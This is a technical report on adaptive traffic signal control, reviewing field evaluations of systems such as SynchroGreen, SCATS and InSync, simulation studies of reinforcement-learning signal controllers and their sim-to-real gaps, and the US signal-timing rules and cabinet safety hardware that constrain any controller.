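On a road where traffic moved at half its free-flow speed before adaptive control, the formula predicts that a trip will take about 12% less time with two signals per mile and about 15% more with eight. The formula is based on only eight roads and accounts for less than a third of the variation, so it can't reliably forecast the results of a particular project. The direction of the effects is plausible, though, because groups of cars can stay together on long stretches between signals, and there is little to gain where traffic already flows freely.

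Most of the counties had no regular schedule for retiming signals, and the plans that the new systems replaced were between one and eight years old. The roads with the oldest plans did not improve the most. In Bartow, where the plans were eight years old, trips became 13% shorter in one direction and 14% longer in the other. On 66th Street in Pinellas County, where the plans were three years old, trips became 11% and 20% shorter. Too much else differed between the roads to isolate the effect of plan age. Bartow's route includes left turns, and builders were working on a new interchange on University Parkway near Sarasota during the "after" measurements. Outdated timings probably increased the new systems' gains somewhere in this study, but we can't tell from the data where or by how much.

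### Neil Street: two tests, two answers

The evaluation of the Neil Street project in Champaign, Illinois, is the most thorough of these and the least favorable. The state installed SynchroGreen at six intersections in early 2015. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues, 2019) first compared that year's traffic with data from 2013. It rated each lane group (the lanes that serve one movement on one approach) by its traffic volume, delay and queue together. Of 83 cases, 41% improved, 30% did not change and 29% got worse.

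The vendor tuned the system again in late 2016 and early 2017. The researchers then ran an on-off test, with conventional plans in February and March 2017 and SynchroGreen in April:

| | 2015 against 2013 (before-after) | April 2017 against February–March 2017 (off, then on) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 83 | 56 |
| Improved | 41% | 5% |
| No change | 30% | 32% |
| Got worse | 29% | 63% |

Among the 56 cases included in both tests, 18 got worse in the first and 35 in the second, so the second test's omission of the off-peak period does not explain the difference. Heavier traffic does not explain it either, since volume fell significantly in 21% of the lane groups when SynchroGreen was on and rose in only 7%. The researchers found no reasonable explanation for 15 of the 35 worse cases. Trips in the busier direction took 45 seconds longer in the morning and 52 seconds longer in the afternoon.

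The change of design may explain part of the reversal, because by 2015 the comparison data were two years old. But the software's settings had also changed, so the two effects can't be separated. A comparison of 2014 with 2016 also found longer trips in the busier direction, so the results for corridor travel times, at least, were consistent.

Adaptive control is supposed to justify its cost when traffic is unusual, but evaluators rarely get to observe it then. Evaluators in Champaign had two chances. The first was the afternoon peak, when traffic was often heavy on Kirby Avenue, which crosses Neil Street. In 40% to 62% of cycles, cars were still queuing on Kirby when the light turned red, while green time on Neil Street went unused. The second was a series of concerts by a popular country singer at the university. One evening, police officers controlled the signal with the pedestrian button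 and gave eastbound concert traffic greens of one to four minutes. They left at about 6:40 pm, and within ten minutes the system was giving the same queue greens of 13 to 15 seconds, while a few seconds of green on Neil Street went unused in some cycles. More green would have helped only a little, because the road beyond the intersection was full.

The state shut SynchroGreen down on 5 May 2017 and put the old plans back into service. In the week before, engineers saw it make adjustments they could not explain and cause backups on side roads while Neil Street was nearly empty. This poor performance was the background to the decision, but the main reason the state gave was uncertainty about maintaining the system and about what it would do if part of it failed. Benekohal and colleagues add that the old plans were already close to the best a conventional system could achieve and would have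 been hard for any adaptive system to beat.

### Gains against well-timed signals

Two further American tests of SCATS suggest that its measured benefit depends on how recently the plans it is compared with were optimised. *A Probe-Vehicle-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Hunter, Wu and colleagues) compared SCATS at 15 intersections in Cobb County, Georgia, with time-of-day plans that engineers had just optimised. According to Martin and Stevanovic, neither system was better, and a survey of drivers found no clear preference. In Gresham, Oregon, where the old plans were three years old, SCATS cut weekday travel time by 16% and delay by 42%.

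A single road in Florida shows the same contrast. Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Arterial Corridor Improvements and Traffic Management Plans in Florida*, compared two days with InSync on and two days with it off on Mayport Road near Jacksonville. With InSync on, southbound trips took 21.2% less time and northbound trips only 4.4% less, possibly because the old signal plans already served northbound traffic well.

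| Place and system | Conventional plans in the comparison | Effect on main-road trips |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Street, Champaign (SynchroGreen) | Close to the best achievable | 45–52 s longer in the busier direction |
| Cobb County (SCATS) | Newly optimised | No clear difference |
| Mesa (adaptive system) | Coordinated plans run in the background | No overall difference |
| Mayport Road, northbound (InSync) | Apparently well timed | 4.4% shorter |
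| Park City (SCATS) | Regularly adjusted | 7.6% shorter in the morning, 3.9% in the afternoon |
| Gresham (SCATS) | Three years old | 16% shorter |
| Mayport Road, southbound (InSync) | Apparently less well timed | 21.2% shorter |

These seven results come from six places and involve different products and measures, so they are not a controlled experiment. But they fit the theoretical prediction that an adaptive system has little left to correct when demand is steady and the plans are current. Martin and Stevanovic noticed that newer and more rigorous studies tend to find smaller benefits than early ones, and suggested that conventional control had improved. By then most American signals used actuated control, which already shortens or skips greens that nobody needs.

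A learned controller that beats a poor fixed-time plan by 30% may do no better than a plan that a technician adjusts twice a month.

Vendors and their consultants quote larger numbers. One consulting firm reported that InSync cut travel time by 42% and raised average speed by 69% on a 1.24-mile road in Salinas, California. These are the same finding, because a trip that takes 42% less time is about 70% faster. InSync's maker also reports that crashes fell by 15% to 30% on five corridors. In Florida, monthly crashes fell by 18% on one corridor and more than doubled on another, where tourism was growing. On Neil Street, serious multi-vehicle crashes fell by about a third, but there were too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and total crashes hardly changed.

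The early evidence for SCATS has a similar limit, because the New South Wales road authority both developed the system and ran its first field evaluation. In that evaluation, in Parramatta in western Sydney, SCATS generally beat fixed-time plans and isolated actuated control. Estimating what SCATS saves Sydney as a whole would also require an assumption about how the city's signals would run without it, which nobody can observe because SCATS has been in use there since the 1970s.

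Official benefit-cost ratios depend on such assumptions. For the Florida corridors, the benefits were 5.4 times the costs, or 12.8 times with crashes included, though a difference of one death could make the crash benefits negative. These calculations usually assume that the first year's percentage saving will last for the life of the system. FHWA thinks that unlikely, because most agencies would have retimed the old signals every three to five years anyway.

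### What agencies report, and why some switch off

The widest survey of adaptive control is NCHRP Synthesis 403, which an American highway research programme published in 2010. USDOT's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012), a federal summary of the survey's lessons, reports that 34 of the 42 North American agencies contacted responded. Agencies in Ireland, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and China also took part. Nearly all respondents were using adaptive control at the time, so the survey is much more informative about running these systems than about agencies that rejected or abandoned them.

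About 70% of the agencies said that their adaptive system performed better or much better than the one it replaced, 14% saw no difference and 5% preferred the old one. One agency in seven had never evaluated its system, so not all of these judgements rest on measurement. Before-after studies made up about two-thirds of the study types that agencies reported. Most agencies said that adaptive control shortened periods of saturation, but a minority said that it made them worse.

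Installation cost an average of about $65,000 per intersection, with a median near $45,000. These totals include new controllers, detectors and communication lines installed at the same time, because few agencies could say what the adaptive part alone had cost. Agencies put the cost of keeping timings up to date at anywhere from a tenth of the conventional cost to four times as much, with an average of about three-quarters. The survey also found that physical upkeep took a smaller share of the budget than the number of adaptive intersections would suggest, contrary to what signal engineers commonly believe, but this result depends on a line fitted after outliers were removed.

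Several agencies regretted their choice of detectors. One had fitted microwave sensors on about half of its streets to save money and found them extremely unreliable. Others wished they had used ordinary wire loops instead of a first-generation video system. In Florida, traffic centres most often named camera detection as their biggest problem. A failed detector may do little harm to a conventional time-of-day plan, but an adaptive system sets its timings from detector data, so an agency that cannot keep its detectors working loses much of the system's benefit.

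The few agencies that had switched their systems off gave several reasons. Some had poorly placed detectors, or hardware and software faults, or saw no benefit. Some found that the system would not work with ramp meters, the signals that limit the rate at which cars enter a motorway. One had budget cuts, staff reassignments and roadworks that removed many of its detectors, all at about the same time. Another kept its system but returned most of the signals to actuated, coordinated control.

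About 90% of agencies with 50 or more adaptive intersections would install the same system again, compared with 47% of those with fewer. Larger agencies have more specialist staff and get more attention from vendors, but agencies with good early results probably also went on to expand.

In hindsight, agencies would have evaluated adaptive systems in detail before buying them. USDOT advises running the intersections under good actuated coordination first, because that alone may bring the improvement an agency wants, and because adaptive control may be unnecessary where traffic is much the same from day to day.

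## What has reinforcement learning shown in simulation, and does it transfer?

In simulation, traffic-signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning have cut delay by 10 to 50 percent compared with conventional signals. When researchers change the detectors, the drivers' behaviour or the time a signal takes to respond, the same controllers often lose that advantage, and some cause gridlock. Most remedies improve performance on some street networks and worsen it on others.

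### Signal control as a Markov decision process

Most research on learned traffic signals uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next one. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deploying these controllers, describes the model's parts for a single intersection.

The state is the information the controller has when it decides. An earlier survey that they cite found that the most common ingredient was queue length (38%), followed by the current phase (11%) and the number of vehicles (10%). The action is the signalling decision. In 62% of works the controller picks the next phase and its duration, and in 32% it adjusts a whole cycle. The reward is a number that scores the result, usually the negative of a quantity to be minimised. It is based on queue lengths in 30% of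 works, vehicle delays in 13% and waiting times in 9%.

The model also needs transition probabilities, such as the chance that ten more seconds of green will leave six cars in the queue. A real intersection has far too many of these to write down, so most methods learn from experience instead.

The controller's goal is the highest total reward over time. Taking the best immediate reward at each step would not achieve this, because a decision that clears one intersection now may jam the next one a minute later. The Q-value takes the later effects into account:

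Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if every later decision is the best one available. The sum runs over all the states s′ that might follow, weighted by their probability. The brackets hold the immediate reward r plus the best Q-value available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the Q-values are right, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

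The basic model assumes that the controller sees the whole state, that traffic always responds with the same probabilities, and that rewards add up. On a street, detectors register only part of the traffic, and drivers pull away more slowly in snow. Some researchers therefore use extended models, where the controller keeps a probability for each state the traffic might be in, or where several controllers act at once. These need more computation, and the basic model remains the usual choice.

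### One learning step

Q-learning, an algorithm from the early decades of the field, starts with rough guesses of the Q-values and corrects one of them after each decision:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience can move the estimate.

Suppose the east-west road at our example crossing has a green light and two queued cars, while nine wait on the north-south road. The controller decides every ten seconds, and its reward is minus the number of queued cars. Its current estimates are −60 for "keep this green" and −64 for "change", so it would normally keep the green. To learn, it sometimes tries the action with the lower estimate, and this time it changes the light.

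The yellow light takes three of the ten seconds. In the other seven, three north-south cars leave and two arrive, and one more car joins the east-west queue. That leaves eight cars queuing on one road and three on the other, so the reward is −11. If the best Q-value in this new state is −50 and γ is 0.9, this step gives a value of −11 + 0.9 × (−50), or −56, for "change", which is 8 higher than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.8 to −63.2.

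The controller still ranks "keep" above "change". If "change" led to the same outcome every time and the other estimates did not move, it would overtake "keep" at the seventh update.

A table of such estimates quickly becomes too large to fill. With eight movements and 0 to 20 cars queuing for each, there are about 38 billion combinations, before counting the current phase. Since the 2010s, researchers have therefore used neural networks, called deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the Q-values of new states from similar states seen in training. Another common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the probability of each action directly and limits how much one training step can change it.

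All of these methods require the controller to try actions that look worse. On a street, this would delay drivers thousands of times, so researchers train controllers in simulators, where it harms no one.

### Where the research stood in 2022

As far as Chen and colleagues knew in 2022, no agency had put a traffic signal controller trained by reinforcement learning into service, although papers in the field commonly named real-world use as their next step. They blamed researchers for concentrating on new algorithms and neglecting everything around them, and named four obstacles. Learned controllers have since reached public roads, including one that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

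One was detection, because a controller that learns from queue lengths or travel times needs street sensors that measure them accurately, and many intersections lack them. Chen and colleagues think a controller needs a way to handle uncertain and failed detectors before it is deployed.

A single controller for 16 intersections with eight options each would have to choose among 281 trillion combinations, so researchers usually give each intersection its own controller and let neighbours exchange messages. Most of the research had not considered what happens when those messages arrive late or not at all, which the fallback modes of SCOOT and SCATS have covered for decades.

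Researchers still had to prove that a controller obeys rules such as minimum green times, make its policy something people can inspect, and account for the variety of road users. Most simulations assumed that all cars had the same size and free-flow speed, but real streets also have pedestrians, buses and fire engines.

Meess, Gerner and colleagues (2022) complained in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, a concept paper from Ingolstadt, Germany, that most test networks were symmetric grids with artificial traffic. They added that researchers had rarely compared learned controllers with the actuated control already used on streets.

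### Claimed records on realistic streets

*Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) had already tested how much those artificial grids mattered. Ault and Sharon noted that researchers had claimed the best performance in the field for several methods, but nobody had compared them on the same streets. They built six tasks from existing simulations of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt, with the real road layout and calibrated traffic. Each city supplied a single intersection, a corridor and a downtown region. The simulations ran in SUMO, an open-source program widely used in transport research that moves every vehicle individually.

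Two of the methods rely on coordination between signals. MPLight trains one neural network for all intersections and aims to reduce "pressure", the difference between the queue waiting to enter a road and the queue already on it. FMA2C has regional manager programs that set goals for the controllers below them. Ault and Sharon compared these with two simple approaches that put an independent learner at each intersection, one using a deep Q-network and the other PPO.

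They first reproduced the original claims on artificial four-by-four grids. MPLight beat max-pressure control, an engineered rule that gives green to the movements with the highest pressure, by 11%, close to the 13% its developers had reported. FMA2C beat the independent Q-learner by 44%.

On the German streets the order changed. The table gives the average delay per vehicle, in seconds, in each method's best training episode:

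| Task | Independent Q-learner | Independent PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one signal | 21 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31 | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 60 | 68 | 78 | 90 |
| Cologne, one signal | 26 | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24 | 22 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne, region | 22 | 21 | 60 | 33 |

The Q-learner beat both coordinated methods on all six tasks. Independent PPO had the lowest delay on four of them, but its training was unstable and did not converge on two. Over the last ten training episodes, the Q-learner performed best on every task except the Cologne region.

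Reporting only the best episode makes unstable methods look better than they are. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight reached its lowest average delay, 78 seconds, at episode 64, but the delay later rose above 200 seconds. Ault and Sharon suspect that one shared network cannot suit intersections with very different layouts, a problem that tests on a regular grid don't reveal.

The benchmark ranks learned methods against one another on streets that resemble real ones. Its conventional baselines are fixed-time plans, max-pressure and a greedy rule that serves the longest queues. They do not include actuated control, which runs most American signals, so the results do not show whether an agency should replace its existing system.

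### Lemgo, Ingolstadt and the test bench

Some groups have tried to bring simulation closer to real conditions. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2022) presents LemgoRL, a tool for training and testing controllers in a realistic simulation of traffic in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. LemgoRL includes a unit of signal logic that keeps any trained controller within the regulations and safety rules. The researchers trained a deep-learning controller in the simulation and compared it with other methods, but the controller changed only simulated lights.

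The government-funded Ingolstadt project planned to go further and end with deployment in the city's road network. It started by giving the policy less to decide. In the city's existing actuated control, engineers set the earliest and latest times in the cycle for each phase change, and the local controller uses its detectors to choose when to switch within that window. The policy only narrows the window.

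Suppose engineers allow a signal to change between seconds 10 and 50 of its cycle. The policy sets a window within those limits by producing two numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.25 and 0.5. The first puts the earliest time a quarter of the way from second 10 to second 50, at second 20. The second puts the latest time halfway from there to second 50, at second 35. The ordinary controller then decides when to switch between those two times. The change always stays between seconds 10 and 50, so the signal still works even if the policy is bad. This restriction probably also limits how much a good policy can gain.

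Meess and colleagues also planned to train their controllers on the information available on the street. A simulator can provide the position of every car, but their controllers would instead use an estimate of the traffic that existing software calculates from detector readings. They intended to start with one intersection and extend the method to more than 100. Their paper describes a plan and reports no results.

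Other researchers have used real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical signal controller switches its outputs as it would at the roadside, while a simulator supplies the traffic. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) cites a May 2026 paper that did this with commercial controllers. Such a test can show whether the hardware accepts a policy's commands in time, but it still belongs to the "simulation only" stage because no real drivers respond to the lights.

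### Better baselines in 2026

Supporters of reinforcement learning can reply that the 2022 complaints describe older work, and that baselines and simulations have since improved. Two 2026 studies support this argument.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a controller trained on the signal structure that American cabinets use. That structure numbers the eight movements at a crossing from 1 to 8, calls each a phase, and arranges them in two "rings" of four. Each ring shows one green at a time. A "barrier" divides the rings, and both must cross it together, so the main street and the cross street never have green at once. This leaves eight permitted pairs of phases. At each decision, the software removes any pair that the rules then forbid (action masking), and the policy chooses among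 the rest.

The researchers compared two learned controllers with fully actuated control, whose timings they had optimised separately for each traffic pattern. They trained one controller on pattern A alone and the other on patterns A, B and C. When tested on pattern A, both cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement.

Both controllers were then tested on traffic patterns that neither had been trained on. Pattern D differs most from A, by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. On D, the controller trained only on A did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both going straight and turning left. The one trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. It made drivers wait slightly longer on two left turns that carried only 60 vehicles an hour, because its reward counts the total delay at the intersection, which so few drivers hardly affect.

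Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that varied training makes a controller robust even when demand is very different, but their measurements suggest a narrower conclusion. Pattern D differs from pattern B by only 0.35, so the controller trained on three patterns had already seen demand much closer to the test. An agency should expect such a policy to work on traffic similar to its training patterns, and would have to know its own traffic well enough for the training to cover its range.

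That coverage takes a lot of simulated time. Each training episode lasts an hour, and the controller with three patterns needed about 1,250 episodes to settle, or 52 days of continuous traffic. The controller with one pattern settled in under 500 episodes.

The test conditions also favour a responsive controller. The intersection is hypothetical, its drivers follow the simulator's default settings, nobody turns right, and the controller knows exactly how many vehicles are in each lane. The researchers kept demand between 50% and 105% of capacity because minimum greens dictate the timing in lighter traffic and maximum greens dictate it in much heavier traffic, so all methods behave alike. Most signals spend many hours a day outside that range, so the average gain over a whole day would be smaller.

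*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) used real hourly traffic counts from one intersection in Kuwait. The controller receives only the total counts that fixed roadside sensors can supply, the data Kuwait's traffic authorities have. In simulation, it cut average delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control and by 34% compared with actuated control. The gains persisted when demand rose or fell by 15%, and when a policy trained on weekdays ran on weekends, when Friday midday prayers change the daily traffic pattern. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

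These studies answer the complaint about weak baselines. But the 34% improvement is several times the few per cent that adaptive control has usually gained over well-maintained plans on real roads. Learning may be that much better than older methods, or the simulator may be easier to control than a real street. Alsaqabi calls this kind of control immediately deployable, yet leaves communication delays and lost data to future work.

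### Sim2Signal's four gaps

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when conditions differ from those in its training simulator. Sim2Signal, published by a group at Arizona State University in September 2026, splits the gap into four parts and measures each separately.

- An *observation* gap means that the controller sees the traffic wrongly. The settings add random errors to the readings, make detectors fail, shorten the stretch of road that they cover to between 100 and 10 metres, or combine all of these.
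- An *action* gap means that the signal does not do what the controller asks. Either a requested change takes 20 to 60 seconds to happen, as it does where a countdown display has to run out first, or the signal's rules forbid some changes and ignore the request.
- A *transition* gap means that traffic behaves differently. Simulated cars carry light or heavy loads, or drive in rain or snow, and so accelerate and brake more gently.
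- A *reward* gap means that the agency wants something the training did not measure, such as lower emissions, fewer near-collisions or fairness between approaches.

In Sim2Signal, researchers trained two kinds of learned traffic-signal controller, a deep Q-network and the pressure-based PressLight, in a simulator called CityFlow. They then ran the controllers in SUMO, a second simulator that stands in for the real world. There are 33 settings, 16 of them for observation. The streets come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place supplies one single intersection and one larger network with up to 16 signals.

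They also tried 18 remedies. Some train the policy under randomly varied conditions to make it more robust to change, a method called domain randomisation. Others try to identify what has changed and correct for it. Each remedy could use up to 300 training episodes, with at most 100 in the "real" simulator.

### What the gaps did

Al Rafi and colleagues found that every gap made the controllers perform worse, by vastly different amounts. The table shows average travel times in seconds at single intersections for the deep Q-network and two engineered rules. Each row gives the remedy that worked best in that case, which an agency could not have known in advance.

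| Intersection and gap | Learned, as trained | Learned, with the gap | With the best remedy | Max-pressure rule | Fixed 30-second greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 20-second delay | 143 | 516 | 167 | 567 | not tested |
| Tempe, snow | 143 | 1,179 | 214 | 307 | 221 |
| Bullhead City, noisy readings | 118 | 1,448 | 135 | 130 | 183 |
| Cologne, noisy readings | 42 | 59 | 58 | 90 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt, noisy readings | 30 | 43 | 43 | 49 | 54 |

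The last three rows all use noise with a standard deviation of 10. In Cologne and Ingolstadt, it made the learned controller some seconds slower, but the controller still beat both rules. In Bullhead City, it caused gridlock. Only 326 vehicles got through in the hour, compared with about 1,370 with a remedy, and a simple 30-second rotation would have served drivers far better.

The largest losses tended to come on congested networks, but the Tempe intersection, the second most congested of the ten, has some of the smallest gaps.

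Delay hurt performance more than any other type of gap between simulation and reality. A controller that makes a request every 10 seconds but waits 20 seconds for the result always has two earlier requests pending. It detects a queue and requests a green, then repeats the request because the queue is still there. By the time the green arrives, the conditions that prompted it have passed. Delay hurt max-pressure control just as badly in Tempe, so the problem is not specific to learned controllers.

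The remedies also worked best on delay. The two successful methods predict the traffic at the moment the request takes effect and choose an action for it. Training with the delay did not help much by itself. In Tempe, a controller that trained with the 20-second delay but still acted on current traffic averaged a travel time of 509 seconds, compared with 516 with no remedy. Prediction helped even when it assumed the wrong delay. When the actual delay was 60 seconds, a method built for 20 seconds still cut travel time in Tempe from 750 seconds to 252.

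The researchers conclude that remedies for the action gap work across the networks they tested, but their detailed results contain an exception. At the single intersection in Hangzhou, with a 30-second delay, one of the two predictive methods raised PressLight's travel time from 481 seconds to 567. Prediction did help the deep Q-network there, cutting its travel time from 570 seconds to 314 or 328, depending on the method. With a 20-second delay, the improvement was much smaller, from 356 seconds to about 326. The size of the gap also depends on local equipment. Where signals have no countdown, a change has to wait only for the yellow and all-red, and for any pedestrians already crossing.

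Rules that forbid certain signal changes did comparatively little damage, even when they ruled out about 43% of all switches. Masking the forbidden actions at the moment of decision reduced the loss further. The researchers could test this only on the four Arizona networks, because only those came with real American signal plans.

For the other gaps, no remedy was safe everywhere. In one test of PressLight, each lane's detector had a 20% chance of being dead and reporting zero. Domain randomisation cut travel time at the Bullhead City intersection from 211 seconds to 162, but raised it on the seven-signal Ingolstadt network from 84 seconds to about 640. The detector failure rate was within the range used in training, so an unfamiliar failure rate cannot explain the increase.

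Detectors fail often enough for this to matter. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a field study in which a quarter of 2,263 freeway loop detectors reported no data for seven months, and the rest lost 29% of their measurements on average.

Methods that estimate what has changed, such as the true count behind a faulty reading, generally recovered more performance than methods that train the policy to ignore the change. There were exceptions, and the researchers present the result as a pattern worth investigating.

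### When the goal itself is wrong

For the reward gap, Sim2Signal compares each policy with an "oracle" trained directly on the agency's real objective. Policies trained only on traffic measures always performed worse than the oracle. Of the three remedies, only the one that tries to infer the real objective from the scores of short trial runs improved results, while the other two did worse than no remedy. Part of the successful remedy's advantage comes from its design, because it keeps the original policy among its candidates and so can never do worse than no remedy.

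Defining the objective was hard even for the researchers. Their first measure of fairness compared how many vehicles the controller had let through from each approach. A gridlocked intersection scored very well because it let through equally few vehicles from every approach. They had to add a penalty for waiting time before a fair policy could score higher than one that caused gridlock.

Safety is even harder to measure in simulation. SUMO's vehicles make emergency stops where real ones would crash, so the benchmark counts near misses, in which one car is less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the car in front. It leaves out conflicts between crossing streams of traffic, which traffic signals are meant to prevent, and it has no pedestrians.

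### What a second simulator can establish

Sim2Signal measures how sensitive learned controllers are to particular faults. It can't measure the gap between simulation and a real street, because the researchers first adjusted its two simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, to match closely. With no fault added, their travel times differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds, so any larger loss must come from the fault. Nobody can calibrate a simulator to a city that closely, and a real street may differ in ways that no one thought to include.

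The benchmark also reports each remedy's five best evaluations, which favors the remedies. It applies one type of gap at a time, but a snowy evening with a broken detector would combine two. Every result comes from a single random seed, though training can turn out very differently between runs. In simulated rain at the Bullhead City intersection, with no remedy, trips averaged 2,147 seconds with the deep Q-network and 141 seconds with PressLight. With one run of each, we can't tell whether PressLight copes better with rain or the deep Q-network had an unlucky training run.

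The 2026 evidence therefore supports half of the defenders' reply. Learned controllers can now beat a carefully optimised actuated signal under the rules of a real cabinet, at least at one simulated intersection with perfect detection. There is less evidence that greater realism is closing the gap. As researchers vary the conditions more carefully, they more often find that a controller that does well on one network fails on another, and that they could not have predicted which.

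The two lines of work have also not yet been combined. Kwesiga and colleagues used exact vehicle counts and left faulty sensors to later research. Al Rafi and colleagues tested faulty sensors thoroughly, but their only conventional baselines were max-pressure control and fixed 30-second greens. An agency would want to see the optimised actuated signal and the learned controller tested with the same failed detectors.

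## What must any controller guarantee before it changes a light?

A controller must not end a green until the minimum green time has passed and pedestrians have had time to finish crossing. It must then run a full yellow, and usually a short all-red, before giving a green to any conflicting movement. In American signal cabinets, the local controller's timers and a separate monitor enforce these rules whichever software picks the phases. A learned controller can therefore misjudge traffic badly without giving green to two crossing streams. But it can still leave a side street at red for an hour, and an agency has to build its own protection against that.

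### What the federal manual fixes and what it leaves open

American signal rules come from the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA (2026) replaced the 2023 text of its 11th edition with a revision dated December 2025. The technical corrections listed in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* did not change the rules on yellow, preemption and flashing lights.

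The manual labels its paragraphs. A Standard binds the agency, Guidance states what it should normally do, an Option lists what it may do, and Support only explains. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), prints the federal text with its own additions, and its chapters show how few of the numbers are Standards:

| Constraint | Typical value | What the federal manual does |
|---|---|---|
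| Minimum green | 5 to 15 s | Leaves it to engineers |
| Yellow | 3 to 6 s | Requires a yellow, recommends the range |
| All-red | Up to 2 s in California | Recommends one where engineering practice calls for it, normally 6 s at most |
| Walk signal | 7 s, or 4 s where few people cross | Recommends 7 s, allows 4 s |
| Pedestrian clearance | Width of the road ÷ 3.5 feet per second | Recommends the speed, requires the resulting time |
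| Gap before conflicting traffic moves | 2 s or more | Requires it |
| Phase order | Depends on the site | Leaves it to engineering judgement |
| Emergency and rail preemption | Yellow keeps its full length | Requires it |

For the length of the yellow, the binding text says only that agencies shall use "engineering practices". In practice this usually means a formula that adds one second of reaction time to the time a driver needs to brake comfortably:

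yellow = 1 + v / 20

Here v is the approach speed in feet per second, and the 20 is twice a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared. At 35 mph the formula gives 3.6 seconds. California requires engineers who have no speed measurements to add 7 mph to a posted limit of 30 mph or more, which raises the yellow on a road posted at 35 mph to 4.1 seconds. CDOT's *Vehicle Change and Clearance Interval Guidelines* gives Colorado's own minimum and maximum values, with rules for rounding and field measurement. FHWA credits well-timed yellows with 36% to 50% less red-light running and 8% to 14% fewer crashes.

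Once engineers have chosen a yellow interval, the manual forbids varying it from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. One project that Chen and colleagues review included the yellow interval in the policy's actions and penalised emergency braking. On an American street, a policy that varied the yellow from cycle to cycle would break a Standard. The manual also bans displays that count down to the yellow for drivers, because research found that they increase crashes. The long delays that countdowns caused in Sim2Signal should therefore not arise on American streets.

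Pedestrians often need a longer green than the traffic beside them. Suppose the north-south road at our example crossing is 60 feet (18 metres) wide, and people cross it while east-west traffic has its green. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) gives figures of 7 seconds for the walk signal and 3.5 feet per second for walking speed. At that speed the crossing takes about 17 seconds, so pedestrians need 24 seconds in all. If the yellow lasts four seconds and the all-red one, those five seconds can count towards the total, so the east-west green must last at least 19 seconds whenever somebody is crossing.

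That rules out the 40-second cycle from the start of this report, which gave the east-west road 12 seconds. The 60-second cycle that SCOOT's optimiser would have reached gives it 20 seconds, one more than the minimum. If many older or disabled people cross, California recommends considering a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second. That raises the minimum to about 23 seconds, which rules out the 60-second cycle too.

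For vehicles, FHWA bases the minimum green on the number of cars that fit between the detector and the stop line, with an absolute floor of 5 to 10 seconds. Conflicting movements must never have green at the same time, but otherwise the federal chapter *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* recommends using engineering judgement to decide the phasing at each intersection. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves that judgement for an engineer or someone working under one, so a trained policy may work only within limits that such a person has set.

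Preemption interrupts the normal signal plan when a train, a boat or an emergency vehicle approaches. The yellow must keep its full length during the change, but the controller may shorten or skip the pedestrian signals. If several vehicles request preemption at once, the recommended order is trains, boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and then buses. Buses normally get only priority, which can extend a green but may not shorten the pedestrian clearance. Signals typically take several cycles to recover from a preemption, as Chen and colleagues note, so a learned policy also needs training on the queues that preemption leaves behind.

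### How the cabinet enforces the rules

The local controller times each phase itself, so it can override an optimiser's commands. If the optimiser sends a command to end a green after four seconds and the minimum is ten, the light stays green for six more. But the controller is also software, and SCOOT once had a bug that could cut a phase below its minimum.

The conflict monitor checks for faults in the controller and in the wiring beyond it. Washington State's transportation department lists "malfunction management unit" as another name for the device. Econolite's *Traffic Cabinet Components and Accessories* (2021) describes models that monitor up to 16 signal channels for conflicting or malfunctioning signals and for faulty operating voltages.

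A card or stored table in the monitor lists which channels may be green together at that intersection. The monitor measures the voltages going out to the lamps, so it can detect a conflict whether the cause is a software bug, a stuck load switch or a crossed wire. If two conflicting channels stay on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor triggers relays that disconnect the load switches from the lamps and connect a flasher. The City of Mesa's *Specification for Traffic Signal Cabinet Assemblies* (2019) lists one monitor, eight load switches, four flash transfer relays and one flasher as separate parts.

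Much of this arrangement is mandatory. The Standards in Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) require every signal to have an independent flasher and a conflict monitor that can start it, and the flashing must continue even with both the controller and the monitor removed. A planned change to flashing must wait for a suitable point in the cycle, but the monitor may start flashing at any moment.

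When a signal is flashing, all its greens are dark except arrows that are always lit. Either the main street flashes yellow and the others flash red, or every approach flashes red. For faults, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red on all sides, which makes every driver stop and take turns. This is slow, but drivers understand it without a working controller.

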